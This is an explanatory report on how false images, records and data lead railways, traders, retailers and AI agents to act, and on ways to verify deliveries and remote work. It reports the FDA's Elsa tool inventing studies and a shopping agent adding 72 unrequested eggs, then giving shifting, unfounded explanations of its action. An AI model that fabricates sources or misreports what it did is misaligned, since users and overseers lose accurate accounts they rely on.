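Assunção, Gandour and Rocha (2023), in *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon*, used cloud cover to estimate how well this kind of monitoring works. Clouds hide new clearings from the satellite, so municipalities under heavy cloud receive less enforcement for reasons unrelated to how much forest people there want to clear. After accounting for rainfall and other differences, they estimate that increasing monitoring and enforcement by half reduced deforestation by about 25%. They measured enforcement by the number of fines, so their result supports alerts combined with penalties but doesn't show how well a remote embargo works by itself.

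The clouds also create false all-clears, because a municipality without alerts may have intact forest or may have had a cloudy month. Early versions of DETER also had difficulty detecting clearings smaller than 25 hectares, so a landowner could clear several small patches without triggering an alert.

Like the EPA, Ibama has to connect a place on a map with a person. Brazil's rural land register helps, but owners draw their own boundaries in it, and neighbours' claims can overlap. Images from before and after a clearing don't depend on the owner, but the name and boundary often come from someone with a reason to misstate them.

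A landowner can contest a fine within 20 days, for example with a clearing permit or proof that the boundary is wrong. To have an embargo lifted, he generally has to show that the land now complies with the law. The embargo can stay in force while officials consider the case. An American operator who disputes a methane notice can keep working, but a Brazilian farmer whose land is embargoed by mistake may lose a loan or a planting season before he wins his appeal.

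Waiting for an inspector would protect that farmer but would also give people who clear forest illegally time to sell the land or fill it with cattle. Acting on the image seems reasonable when the register is undisputed and no permit exists. If two parties claim the same land, an official should first find out who owns it, which may require a visit.

### The FDA's choice of targets

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories that make food, medicines and medical devices. In June 2025, it introduced Elsa, an AI tool that helps staff read, write and summarise documents. The agency said it was already using Elsa to identify high-priority inspection targets. It didn't explain in its announcement how Elsa did this or how often inspectors followed the tool's suggestions.

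In July 2025, CNN reported that FDA employees had seen Elsa invent studies and misrepresent real research. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, told CNN that he had not heard those specific concerns and that staff did not have to use the tool. Jeremy Walsh, the agency's head of AI, acknowledged that Elsa, like other language models, could make things up.

These complaints concerned scientific research, so they don't show that Elsa sent an inspector to the wrong factory. If Elsa made similar errors about factories, an inspector would probably notice an invented violation on arrival, but if a summary left out a real violation, a dangerous factory could move down the inspection list.

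Voluntary use offers little protection when Elsa helps choose inspections. A scientist who distrusts Elsa can read a study herself, but an inspector who receives a list of factories may not know that Elsa helped write it. In December 2025, the FDA announced that it would also offer its staff AI agents for work including inspections and compliance.

The FDA could require a link to the original record for every reason Elsa gives, which would expose invented violations before anyone travels. Finding the omissions would take more work, because staff would have to read the full files of some factories that Elsa ranked low, and inspectors would have to visit a randomly chosen few of them.

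## Case reports of false records and images that moved goods or stopped services

A mistaken methane notice can lead a site owner to investigate needlessly. Other false claims have led people to stop trains on a railway line, hand truckloads of goods to thieves and, at one trading company, pay about $500 million for nickel, most of which never arrived. Of the cases below, only an unwanted grocery order involved an AI agent. In the others, people or ordinary software acted on pictures, carrier records, shipping documents and product data, which agents now read too.

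### Carlisle Bridge, Lancaster

On the night of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire in north-west England. A picture that seemed to show serious damage to Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster, then spread on social media. According to Misbar's *UK Rail Disruptions After AI-Generated Image Bridge Collapse Circulates* (2025), Network Rail, which operates Britain's rail infrastructure, learned of the picture at 00:30 and immediately suspended all services over the bridge.

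Engineers went to the bridge and found it intact. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025) reports that the line had reopened by 2 a.m., and 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) reports that 32 passenger and freight services were delayed.

The picture probably came from an AI image tool, but the law firm CMS noted two weeks later that its origin was still unverified (*When a fake photo stops the trains*, 2025). No AI agent took part in the decision to stop the trains.

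The transport minister Hendy (2025) said in *Railways*, a written answer to Parliament, that Network Rail had treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public. In such cases, staff slow or stop the trains and send someone to inspect, while looking for other evidence from train drivers, cameras and sensors on the structure.

Stopping the trains was reasonable because a needless stop costs far less than an accident on a broken bridge. If a stop costs £50,000 and an accident would cost £100 million, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of real damage is above 1 in 2,000. A picture of a particular bridge, hours after an earthquake in the area, is enough evidence to put the chance at least that high. The stop was also easy to reverse, and the inspection that could end it began at once. A company that lets an agent stop trains or machines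 should make it request an inspection at the same time. Otherwise, a false alarm could last until someone happens to question it.

By the same calculation, stopping trains is still the better choice even if 99 out of 100 such pictures are fake. Network Rail therefore can't solve the problem by becoming more sceptical, and anyone with an image tool may be able to hold up a line for 90 minutes. Faster checks would help more. A camera covering the whole bridge might show within five minutes whether it is damaged, though it might miss a crack underneath. Hendy did not say whether Carlisle Bridge had cameras or sensors.

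Passengers and freight customers lost time. Briefly's *Officials Halt Dozens of Trains Due to AI Hoax* quotes Network Rail telling the BBC that such hoaxes cause delays "at a cost to the taxpayer". CMS asked who should pay for the inspections and refunds, and noted that nobody had opened a formal investigation.

### Real goods, false carriers

In a fictitious pickup, a thief poses as a carrier and a warehouse hands over the goods. The thief might take over a real carrier's email account and use it to accept a load that a freight broker has advertised. The broker looks up the carrier and finds a valid licence, insurance and a good record, all of which belong to the real company, so the broker sends the thief the pickup number. When a driver arrives with that number, the warehouse loads his truck.

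Someone falsely claims to be the carrier, and the goods are released because the number they give matches. Often nobody makes a physical check until the goods fail to arrive at the customer's dock, perhaps a day or two later, when they may already be in another state. The owner of the goods, the broker, the real carrier or an insurer then bears the loss, depending on their contracts.

Verisk, a data company whose CargoNet unit records cargo crime in the United States and Canada, warns that criminals also take over carriers' internet-based phone systems. A broker who follows the usual advice and calls the carrier on a number from an independent source could therefore reach the thief. Verisk adds that a criminal can change the delivery address after an honest carrier has collected the load, so a check made only when choosing the carrier would miss this.

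Food Logistics reports that some criminals have bought reputable carriers and booked loads under the companies' own licences with no intention of delivering them. The carrier's identity is genuine in these cases, so the only false part of the booking is the promise to deliver. A tracker hidden in the cargo can reveal the theft sooner if the shipper compares its position with the address on the original order, rather than one that someone changed later.

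The loss figures cover all cargo theft, including trailers stolen from car parks. Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses Surge to Estimated $725 Million in 2025* (2026) counted 3,594 supply chain crimes that year, almost the same as in 2024, but estimated losses rose by 60%. Verisk's *Incident Volume Falls as Organized Crime Reshapes Cargo Theft Landscape* (2026) estimated losses of $131.6 million for the first quarter of 2026. Verisk later estimated more than $359 million for the first half of the year, which implies about $227 million for the second quarter.

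No published total separates out the losses caused by false identities. FleetOwner's *Holiday-season cargo theft surges as thieves expand tactics and target high-demand freight* (2025) says straight theft, where thieves take the goods without deception, still caused most losses. If that also holds for CargoNet's 2025 total, fraud of all kinds caused less than half of it, or under about $360 million.

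Fraud seems to be falling more slowly than other theft. Truckers News' *Fewer, but more valuable, cargo thefts occurred during second quarter* reports that incidents CargoNet classed as theft fell from 488 in the second quarter of 2025 to 378 in the same quarter of 2026, while fictitious pickups fell only slightly. A press release for Overhaul's *U.S. Cargo Theft Dipped in Q1 2026* (2026) reports a 31% rise in deceptive pickups in the first quarter. CargoNet's owner, Verisk, and Overhaul both sell protection against cargo theft, so they have an interest in drawing attention to it.

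None of these sources reports that an AI agent hired a thief as a carrier. But an agent that chooses carriers by licence, insurance and record would rely on the same information that deceived the brokers. FleetOwner recommends slower, more careful checks at pickup. A faster booking system would make these thefts easier, but a dock worker who can hold a truck for 20 minutes may prevent one.

### Nickel that was steel

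Trafigura, a commodity trading company, paid about $500 million for 107 cargoes that shipping documents described as high-purity nickel. The sellers were companies connected with the businessman Prateek Gupta. In *Trafigura v Gupta and others*, the High Court judge Saini (2026) found that Gupta had masterminded a fraud. Trafigura later sold the contents of nearly all of the 91 cargoes at the centre of the case for just under $10 million, about 2% of what it had paid for them.

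The key documents were bills of lading, which a shipping company issues as receipts for cargo and which allow the holder to claim it. Trafigura relied on these documents when it paid for the cargoes, while ships carried containers of cheap metal between ports.

The fraud lasted partly because nobody was waiting to use the nickel. Gupta's companies promised to buy the cargoes back, so Trafigura was in effect lending them money during the voyage, with the metal as security. It financed this with a credit line from Citi. A factory that needed nickel would have opened the containers when they arrived, but Trafigura had little reason to check them as long as Gupta's companies repaid on time.

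The paperwork contained clues. Trafigura lacked certificates of analysis, which state what a metal contains, and many bills carried a customs code for other nickel products. Saini did not consider the codes a warning sign because practice varies between countries and Citi had not questioned them either. An AI agent could have compared every code and listed every missing certificate. That might have led someone to open a container, but the sellers might also have responded by correcting the codes and forging the certificates. A weighbridge could not have distinguished 20 tonnes of steel from 20 tonnes of nickel.

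In October 2022, Citi asked for inspections. The sellers took almost two weeks to agree on a list of containers. They first agreed to let a firm they had chosen inspect two cargoes. The Indian authorities had penalised that firm for false statements in earlier certificates. When Trafigura insisted on its own inspectors, the sellers objected. Saini concluded that they had planned to get a false report from a friendly inspector. Gujarat's plants had the same option while they chose their own pollution auditors.

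On 9 November, inspectors in Rotterdam opened a sample of containers and found what appeared to be carbon steel. Citi had already stopped lending by then. Trafigura asked the sellers what the other containers held. An internal spreadsheet listed mostly stainless steel, but someone changed "stainless steel" to "nickel alloys" before sending it to Trafigura. Trafigura could only check reliably by opening more containers, which took one to two weeks each time. Fastmarkets' *Trafigura faces alleged nickel swindle* reported that Trafigura had examined only about 15% of the containers by mid-February 2023.

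In two other trades, the nickel may have been real, but a second company held bills of lading for it, and the shipping line said it had never issued Trafigura's copies. Trafigura had paid $6.6 million. Opening the containers would have shown whether they held nickel, but not who owned it, so Trafigura needed to check its bills of lading with the shipping line before paying.

Trafigura bore the loss, at least at first, and wrote off $577 million (Fortune, 2023). The same article mentions earlier metal frauds that used fake warehouse receipts and containers of painted rocks. Gupta claimed that Trafigura's own traders had proposed the scheme. Saini rejected this and held him liable for deceit, but Trafigura may struggle to collect. By the time of the judgment, one of the selling companies was under a winding-up order, another was in liquidation and a third no longer appeared on its company register.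 Nothing in the judgment suggests that AI played a part.

### Target Canada

The American retailer Target opened its first Canadian shops in March 2013 and announced its withdrawal less than two years later. For *The Last Days of Target*, Castaldo interviewed nearly 30 former employees about what went wrong. Inexperienced staff had to enter details of about 75,000 products into the ordering system in a hurry, often from unreliable supplier information. They accidentally mixed up inches and centimetres, swapped width and length, and entered the wrong currency. An internal team estimated that the data were accurate about 30% of the time, compared with 98–99% in the United States.

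Such errors could hold up goods. For example, if an employee ordered 1,000 toothbrushes and recorded them as ten boxes of 100, but the supplier sent four boxes of 250, the warehouse software would not recognise the shipment and workers would have to set it aside. Target had also ordered far too much, based on optimistic sales forecasts. Its three warehouses overflowed and trucks queued outside, while customers found empty shelves.

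Head office often couldn't see the problem because its software showed products as in stock. Shop staff then phoned to ask where they were. This resembles phantom stock, except that many of the goods existed and were stuck in a warehouse. Some analysts made the problem worse by switching off automatic reordering. Managers judged them by how many of their products were in stock, and the analysts had discovered that the system didn't report a product as missing when reordering was off. Two people involved in the discovery said that some of the switching off may have been accidental.

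Several checks helped, but slowly. In late 2012, Target staff spent two weeks confirming product details with suppliers. In the first shops, employees walked the aisles and restocked by hand because the automatic system was unreliable. In 2014, a new head of the Canadian business had automatic reordering fully turned on, which revealed how many products were missing. Target also added a program that rejected malformed entries, such as a barcode with a missing digit. The program could not have caught wrong dimensions that looked plausible, which an employee could have found in a minute by measuring the product.

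Target lost US$941 million in Canada in the first year, and about 17,600 people eventually lost their jobs. Fortune (2015) describes disputes with suppliers over goods that Target had ordered in the 30 days before it sought creditor protection.

Bad data were only one cause. Target had committed to opening 124 shops in under a year, and the Trade Commissioner Service's *Lessons from the greatest supply chain disaster in Canadian history* also mentions high prices. Castaldo's sources were anonymous, and the consultancy that installed the main software denied any connection with the problems. By late 2014, the shelves were much better stocked, but too few customers came, and correcting the data had not won back shoppers who had already gone elsewhere.

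The system was ordinary business software with no AI agent. An agent with the same data could have placed bad orders faster, but it might also have detected errors such as a toothbrush listed as a metre wide.

### Seventy-two eggs

The only case here that involves an AI agent is very small. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reports that in November 2026 Matt Smith, who works for an investment firm, gave his agent a photo of a shopping list. The agent added four cartons of 18 eggs to the online basket, and Smith checked out, apparently without noticing them. He says the list did not include eggs.

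The agent made the false claim here by treating eggs as something Smith wanted. Smith triggered the delivery by checking out, and he presumably paid for the eggs. When he asked why they had been added, the agent first suggested that it had misread the list, then said it had added them for no reason. Neither answer is good evidence of what happened, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of the cause.

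The account rests on Smith's screenshots, and a photograph of the list, the shop's receipt and the agent's log would strengthen it. It is believable, given that the café agent Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, but one case isn't enough to tell how often agents add things nobody requested. A budget cap would probably not have stopped the order for Smith's eggs. Smith or a separate program could have caught them by comparing the basket with his list before he paid.

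### Who pays when an agent acts

When a hoaxer is anonymous, a thief disappears or a fraudster's companies go bankrupt, the loss stays with whoever acted on the false claim. If a company's AI agent acted on it, the company may try to recover the money from the agent's vendor.

Foley & Lardner describe four situations that manufacturers should expect:

| What the agent does | Likely loss |
|---|---|
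| Orders too much because demand data are wrong or duplicated | Storage costs and unsold goods |
| Cuts reserve stock because supplier data are out of date | A stopped production line and late deliveries |
| Mistakes a delay in the data for a delayed shipment | Unnecessary air freight |
| Sends temperature-sensitive goods along a hot or cold route | Spoiled goods and possible injury claims |

Standard vendor contracts usually limit the vendor's liability for losses like these to the fees paid, often a year's subscription, according to Foley & Lardner. Suppose a manufacturer pays $60,000 a year for an agent that reads the same demand file twice and orders $900,000 of unneeded parts. If the manufacturer can resell the parts for $500,000, it loses $400,000 and can recover at most $60,000 from the vendor. It may recover nothing, because many contracts also exclude consequential damages (knock-on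 losses such as downtime and lost production).

The manufacturer would also have to prove what caused the error. The vendor could blame the demand file, the file's supplier could blame the settings, and the company that installed the agent could point out that nobody was supervising it. Foley & Lardner advises manufacturers to agree in advance who must validate each data source, and to require logs that show why the agent acted. The firm also recommends higher liability limits for software that acts without human approval. Responsibility for the data is likely to be the hardest point to negotiate, because a vendor may reasonably refuse to insure a customer against the customer's bad stock records.

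New European Union rules will help injured people more than companies. The Product Liability Directive treats software and AI as products, and according to Inside Privacy, it makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) says that, following a correction to the original text, it applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Older products remain under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. This could affect agents, because vendors often replace the underlying AI model.

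The directive lets individuals claim for injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. It does not compensate a manufacturer for unsold parts or a hospital for a spoiled pallet, and a customer who receives 72 unwanted eggs has no claim unless the eggs damage something. Of Foley & Lardner's four situations, the spoiled goods are the most likely to lead to a claim. A patient injured by cetuximab that an agent had sent through extreme heat might have a claim against the maker of the medicine or the maker of the agent.

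The patient would still have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused an injury. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and they can order a company to present its evidence in an understandable form. If the agent chose the route because a carrier falsely reported that its trailer was refrigerated, the vendor could argue that the software worked properly and the carrier lied. The patient could reply that software for moving medicine is defective if it accepts such a claim without a temperature reading. Courts will have to decide how much checking people are entitled to expect from the software.

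Reed Smith also says that companies can't use a contract to exclude liability for software defects under the directive. A vendor's $60,000 limit would therefore not bind the patient, though it could still bind the hospital or manufacturer that signed the contract. Some national laws may not be ready in time. When Reed Smith reviewed the 27 member states in summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished adopting the rules.

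### What case reports leave out

The Lancaster picture made the news because trains stopped. If railway staff had quickly recognised it as fake, few people would have heard about it. The case therefore can't show whether such pictures usually stop trains or rarely do.

Case reports also omit false claims that nobody discovers. Trafigura and Gupta's companies made 542 trades worth about $3.3 billion, and the court case concerned 107 of them. Many of the other 435 presumably ended when Gupta's companies bought the cargo back, so Trafigura had no reason to open the containers. Saini describes the goods in the whole trade as nickel, "or at least what purported to be Nickel".

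A list of known incidents depends on how someone classifies them. The OECD keeps a public database of AI incidents that uses AI to label news articles. Its entry *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* (2025) labels the BBC's article as not describing an AI incident, but labels a Yahoo article with the same headline as describing one.

Few serious cases involving AI agents are known, but that is only weak evidence that agents are safe. Companies may not yet give agents enough freedom to cause a large loss, and a company that suffers one may record it as a supplier's mistake or settle privately with the vendor. The incident with Smith's eggs became public because he posted the screenshots himself.

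Network Rail could provide better evidence by publishing every unconfirmed damage report it receives, with how long each check took and what it found. This would show how many hoaxes staff catch and how many stop trains. It would not reveal damage that nobody reported, which engineers can find only by inspecting bridges that appear fine.

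## Tests of methods for verifying deliveries and remote work

Byrne Hobart, a customer in Austin, Texas, ordered a poke bowl through the delivery company DoorDash. *A DoorDash Driver Was Fired for Using AI to Fake Food Delivery* (Small, 2026) reports that the driver accepted the order, immediately marked it as delivered and sent an AI-generated picture of the food at Hobart's front door. No food had arrived. Hobart posted the picture online beside a photograph of his real door, which looked nothing like the one in the picture.

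DoorDash banned the driver and gave Hobart a refund and credit, and his meal eventually came. The company said it uses technology and human review to detect fraud, but in this case the customer reported it. The Takeout's *DoorDash AI Delivery Scam Gets One Driver Banned In Texas* explains that drivers can normally send only photographs taken in the app. Hobart guessed that someone had used a stolen account on a phone with its security restrictions removed.

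The delivery time was better evidence than the image. Nobody can collect a meal and drive it across town in a few seconds, so a simple rule that held back impossibly fast deliveries could have caught this one without any check of the image.

### One box, seven kinds of evidence

Suppose a courier is due to deliver a box of cetuximab to a hospital pharmacy. He might never come, or he might leave the box at the wrong building. The box might be empty, or the medicine might have become too warm on the way. The table shows which of these problems each kind of evidence would reveal if nobody has faked the evidence.

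| Evidence | Courier never came | Wrong building | Empty box | Medicine too warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Yes | Sometimes | No | No |
| Photograph | Yes | Sometimes | No | No |
| Location record | Yes | Usually | No | No |
| Scan by the courier | Sometimes | No | No | No |
| Weight on the hospital's scale | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Temperature log | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pharmacist opens the box | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

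A courier can forge the recipient's signature on a phone screen, and few companies would compare it with a known signature. Even a genuine signature usually doesn't confirm the contents, because the recipient signs before opening the box. Some couriers instead ask for a code that the company has sent to the recipient. A code is harder to fake, but a dishonest courier can phone the recipient and ask for it.

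A photograph can show a box at a door, but the courier can pick the box up afterwards. He can also reuse an old picture if the app allows uploads.

A phone creates a location record by calculating its position from satellite signals. The position is usually accurate to within several metres under open sky, but it is less accurate near tall buildings and may not distinguish the pharmacy from the ward above it. Software on the phone can also supply a false position. Location data attached to a photograph is even easier to change, because anyone can edit it on a computer.

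A barcode scan shows only that a scanner read a number. A copy of the label scans equally well, so a courier can scan a delivery from home. A radio tag answers a signal from a reader and doesn't need to be in view, so a reader can count a whole pallet at once. But metal and liquids, including liquid drugs such as cetuximab, weaken the signal. If a reader detects 98% of tags, a full pallet of 50 boxes will appear to be missing one box on average. A reader can also detect a tag on an empty box.

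Weighing the box immediately shows whether it is empty, but not whether the contents were replaced with something equally heavy. It can also miss small losses. A scale accurate to 100 grams can't detect the theft of one 40-gram vial.

A temperature log comes from a sensor that records the temperature at one spot every few minutes, so a sensor in the middle of a pallet may stay cool while the boxes at the edge get too warm. If the sensor is accurate to within half a degree, a reading of 7.8°C doesn't show whether the medicine stayed below 8°C.

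The pharmacist's confirmation is the strongest evidence of what arrived, if she opens the box before confirming. She still needs the log, because medicine that has been warm can look normal. Recipients can also lie, for example to get a refund. Hobart acknowledged that his story would be "pretty easy" to fake, according to ARY News' *DoorDash confirms driver used AI image to fake delivery* (2026). His story became more credible when another Austin customer described the same trick by a driver with the same display name.

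In 2025, a former driver pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal more than $2.5 million from DoorDash through deliveries that never took place (Associated Press, *A DoorDash driver says he helped steal more than $2.5 million*, 2025).

### How well people spot AI-made pictures

Test results range from barely better than guessing to fairly good. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) showed 165 people real photographs and AI-generated pictures of men and women. Participants told them apart correctly 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Quick answers were little better than guesses, and accuracy improved when people looked for longer.

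People did much better in two other tests. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), they correctly identified 76% of AI-generated images and 74% of real photographs. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) reports that 1,664 people scored 85% on average in a test that used portraits from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3.

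The choice of pictures probably explains much of the difference. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most convincing results. A fraudster would do the same, so the 54% may be the best guide to a deliberate fake. These tests used pictures of people, where viewers can look for strange hands or skin. A cardboard box on a doorstep offers fewer such clues, but a delivery company may have earlier photographs of the same door, which the people in these tests did not have.

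Even good accuracy produces many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 delivery photographs are fake:

| Reviewer | Fakes caught | Real photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People who identify 76% of fakes and 74% of real photographs | 76 | 25,974 |
| Software that identifies 95% of both | 95 | 4,995 |

The software in this example is invented. Its results look much better, but only about one in 54 of its warnings concerns a fake. A company that banned every driver the software flagged would mostly ban honest ones. The warnings could still help it decide when to ask the customer whether the food arrived.

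Real detectors also tend to do worse on pictures from new image generators and on pictures that a messaging app has compressed. A detector's score on last year's fakes may therefore be a poor predictor of its score on next year's.

### Signed photographs and sensor readings

Another approach is to record where a picture came from. Content Credentials is an open standard for attaching a signed history to a file. With a camera that supports it, the process works roughly like this:

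1. The manufacturer puts a secret digital key in the camera and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When someone takes a photograph, the camera computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image data.
3. The camera combines the hash with details such as the time and the camera model, and signs this record with its secret key.
4. If someone edits the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds a new signed record that lists the changes and refers to the earlier one.
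5. The recipient's software computes the hash again, checks the signature with the public key and confirms that the certificate comes from an issuer it trusts.

If the hash and signature match, the recipient knows which device, or at least which kind of device, made the file, and that nobody has altered it since. This check would expose an AI-generated picture passed off as an unedited photograph, unless the forger had a trusted key.

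But the camera signs whatever is in front of the lens, so a courier can photograph a fake doorstep on a good screen and get a valid signature. Two measures can help, although neither shows what is inside the box. A depth sensor can detect that the screen is flat. The hospital could also send the courier a random number when he arrives and require him to write it on the box before taking the picture, which would give him only a minute or two to produce a new fake.

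A missing signature proves little while most phones and cameras don't add one and some apps remove it when they process an image. A company can avoid this problem by requiring its couriers to use a particular device or app, but a buyer can't require that of every small supplier.

Sensors can sign their readings in the same way. If a temperature logger numbers each reading before signing it, nobody can delete the readings from a hot afternoon without leaving a gap in the numbers. But a driver can still put the logger in a cool bag and leave the medicine in the sun. A tamper-evident seal that attaches the logger to the box makes this harder.

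In *Cognitive oracles*, Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto (2026) design a system for paying out carbon credits, in which a landowner submits satellite images and software checks whether the trees are still there. A cryptographic proof shows that the agreed software produced the result, and a human jury settles disputes. The proof prevents the operator from inventing a result, but the software can still mistake a seasonal change for lost trees. Esposito and colleagues conclude that the system makes economic sense only if disputes are rare.

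### Two sources that fail together

Companies often ask couriers for a photograph and a location record, assuming they are unlikely to fake both. Whether this works depends on how a courier fakes them.

Suppose 100 reported deliveries never took place, and the photograph check and the location check each wrongly pass ten of them. If the errors are unrelated, a company that requires both checks will pay for one of the 100 on average.

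Now suppose eight of the 100 couriers used an altered phone that fakes the picture and the position together. Each check still wrongly passes ten deliveries, but eight of those deliveries are the same for both checks. The company pays for at least eight missing boxes, although testing each check separately would show the same error rates as before.

The hospital would do better to pair the photograph with its own scale. If the scale also misses 10% of false deliveries, but for reasons unrelated to the courier's phone, the expected number of missing boxes that pass both checks is back to one. A tracker in the truck is somewhere in between. The courier may not control it, but it shows only that the truck reached the right dock, not that the courier unloaded anything.

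An AI agent that compares sources should therefore record where each one originated.

### Walmart Canada's freight invoices

Walmart Canada combined several sources into one record to settle disputes over freight bills. About 60 trucking companies carried close to 500,000 loads a year for the company, and nearly 200 pieces of data could affect an invoice, including fuel, distance and waiting time. Walmart and the carriers had kept separate records, which often didn't match. *Walmart Canada leverages blockchain to solve a billing nightmare* reports that Walmart disputed almost 70% of the invoices in peak periods.

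The software company DLT Labs built DL Freight, a system that shows Walmart Canada and its carriers the same data about each load and calculates the bill as events happen. For example, GPS data from a truck can trigger a waiting fee when the truck crosses a virtual boundary around a warehouse. According to LF Decentralized Trust's *DLT Labs™ & Walmart Canada Transform Freight Invoice Management with Hyperledger Fabric*, Walmart then pays with "no further checks or balances".

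That case study reports that about 70% of invoices were disputed before the system was introduced and 1.5% afterward. It also reports that approving an invoice used to take six to eight weeks, and sometimes months, but now takes less than a week. Other accounts differ slightly. RILA's *Using Block Chain to Solve Supply Chain Challenges*, a summary of a talk by two Walmart Canada managers, reports a fall in disputes from over 70% to under 1%, and SupplyChainBrain reports a fall to below 2%.

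These figures come from Walmart and its vendor. Even the Harvard Business Review account had a Walmart Canada executive and two DLT Labs executives among its four authors, according to Supply Chain Digest (2022). The comparison may also overstate the improvement, because if the 70% applied only to peak periods, disputes were presumably less common in ordinary months.

The experience of Bison Transport, a trucking company, supports the general picture, though. Rod Hendrickson, a finance executive there, used to deal with hundreds or even thousands of disputed items at a time, and the company had millions of dollars in overdue invoices. In one check after the change, he found a single disputed transaction in a day.

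The improvement is probably real, but it means that Walmart and its carriers agree more often, which doesn't show that the invoices are accurate. Suppose a driver spends an hour eating lunch inside the virtual boundary and the software adds a waiting fee. Walmart and the carrier see the same GPS record, so neither disputes the bill, and the invoice counts as a success. The old disputes were slow and expensive, but they sometimes gave people a reason to ask what had happened at the dock.

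DLT Labs' presentation, on Hyperledger's site, lists "Proof of delivery eliminated" among the benefits. That saves paperwork but makes the tracking data more important. Walmart could test the data by choosing 500 undisputed invoices at random and comparing them with warehouse camera footage. If 2% were wrong, that would suggest about 10,000 undisputed invoices a year are wrong.

The same presentation assumes that half of 500,000 deliveries lead to a dispute, that staff handle each disputed invoice three times, and that each time costs $25. This comes to $18.75 million a year. It is a sales estimate, but it suggests that a company could pay for many random checks and still save money.

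### Agents that pay people on proof

AI agents face the same problem when they hire strangers through the marketplace RentAHuman. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that, by its own count, the marketplace had more than 776,000 registered workers by July 2026. The tasks include checking whether a shop address exists.

Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, describes how AI agents hire and pay people through RentAHuman. An agent searches for people by location, skill and hourly rate, or posts a task and picks from the applicants. The platform holds the money while the person does the work. The worker then uploads evidence, typically a photograph with a time or location attached, and the agent reviews it. If the agent decides the task is complete, the platform releases the payment automatically.

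The worker therefore chooses the evidence and earns money if the agent accepts it. If the job is a $10 photograph of a shopfront, the agent might accept a picture taken from the internet. The agent could ask for something harder to find online, such as a photograph showing today's menu in the window, but the worker can add a menu with an image generator.

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined the evidence that 779 listings requested. Of these, 58% asked for written confirmation, 37% for a photograph, 27% for a video and 11% for proof of location. Among the 72 listings with an agent or bot label, 57% asked for a photograph, but only two asked for proof of location. This suggests that agents may rely heavily on pictures, although the labels are unverified and the 72 listings came from 20 display names.

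Requiring workers to prove their identity or location also exposes their private information. YeckehZaare found requests for some proof of identity in 31% of listings. An agent that demands more proof from every worker may get better evidence, but it also collects data that it could lose or misuse.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examines 303 listings from the platform's first weeks. About a third were posted through software channels, though a person may have been behind some of them. One account named "Claude" offered $10 for photographs of a glacier with the original location data attached. A worker could have edited that data at home.

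In another set of listings, an automated system paid people to phone an organisation, such as a public library, and send the answers to a web address. The answers apparently went into software without human review. A worker could have invented the library's opening hours without calling, and any later decision based on them would have relied on false information.

Workers can also go unpaid. One of the researchers applied for a task, followed an Instagram page as requested and submitted a screenshot, but nobody accepted the application or paid for the work. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no hired worker, so a "completed" label on this platform is weak evidence that anyone did the task.

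The robotaxi company Waymo has a task that is easier to verify. Its cars can't drive off with a door open, so in Atlanta it has tested paying DoorDash drivers to close doors that passengers leave ajar. Euronews (2026) reports that both companies confirmed the pilot. One driver was offered $6.25 for accepting the job and $5 more for completing it, according to Fortune (2026). Waymo presumably doesn't need a photograph, because the car's own sensors can register that the door is shut and the worker can't easily fake that signal.

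Few tasks come with such a sensor. For the rest, an agent could hire another worker to repeat a random 10% of the jobs, as in a back-check on a pollution auditor. At $25 each, the median price in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample, this would add $2.50 to the average cost of a task. The agent should not tell the new worker what the original one reported, because the new worker could then collect the $25 by agreeing with the report without repeating the job.

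### Hold, stage, sample or look first

A hospital that can't verify every claim can still limit the harm from false ones. The hospital in the inspection game handles 1,000 boxes a month, and each check costs $20. Suppose also that each box is worth $1,000, an extra delivery costs $30, and suppliers borrow at 8% a year.

| Response | Monthly cost | Delay | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold each payment for seven days | About $1,500, which suppliers bear at first | None for the goods | Patients may still lack medicine |
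| Start 50 unfamiliar orders with a small trial delivery | $1,500 | A few days for those orders | A supplier may cheat after the trial |
| Open 10% of boxes at random | $2,000 | Minutes for those boxes | About 90% of honest mistakes remain |
| Require a check before 50 irreversible steps | $1,000 | Minutes to hours for those steps | Someone has to identify the steps |

Holding payment costs little and gives the pharmacist time to open the box, but it works only if she opens it before the deadline. The freelance marketplace Upwork lets clients review finished work before it releases the money (Upwork's *Trust and safety for clients*). On another platform, Solar Staff, the system accepts the work automatically if the client doesn't respond within 15 days (Solar Staff's *Secure transactions*). This protects workers from clients who never reply, but it also means that a false claim is paid if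 the client doesn't check in time. Suppliers may also raise their prices to cover the wait, and small suppliers may not be able to afford to wait.

Acting in stages means first taking the steps that are easy to reverse and leaving the others until better evidence arrives. An agent that finds a new supplier could order five boxes, wait for the pharmacist to open them and then order the other 45. If the supplier is a fraud, the hospital loses $5,000 instead of $50,000. The agent can place larger orders as the supplier delivers, whereas a budget cap limits every order equally.

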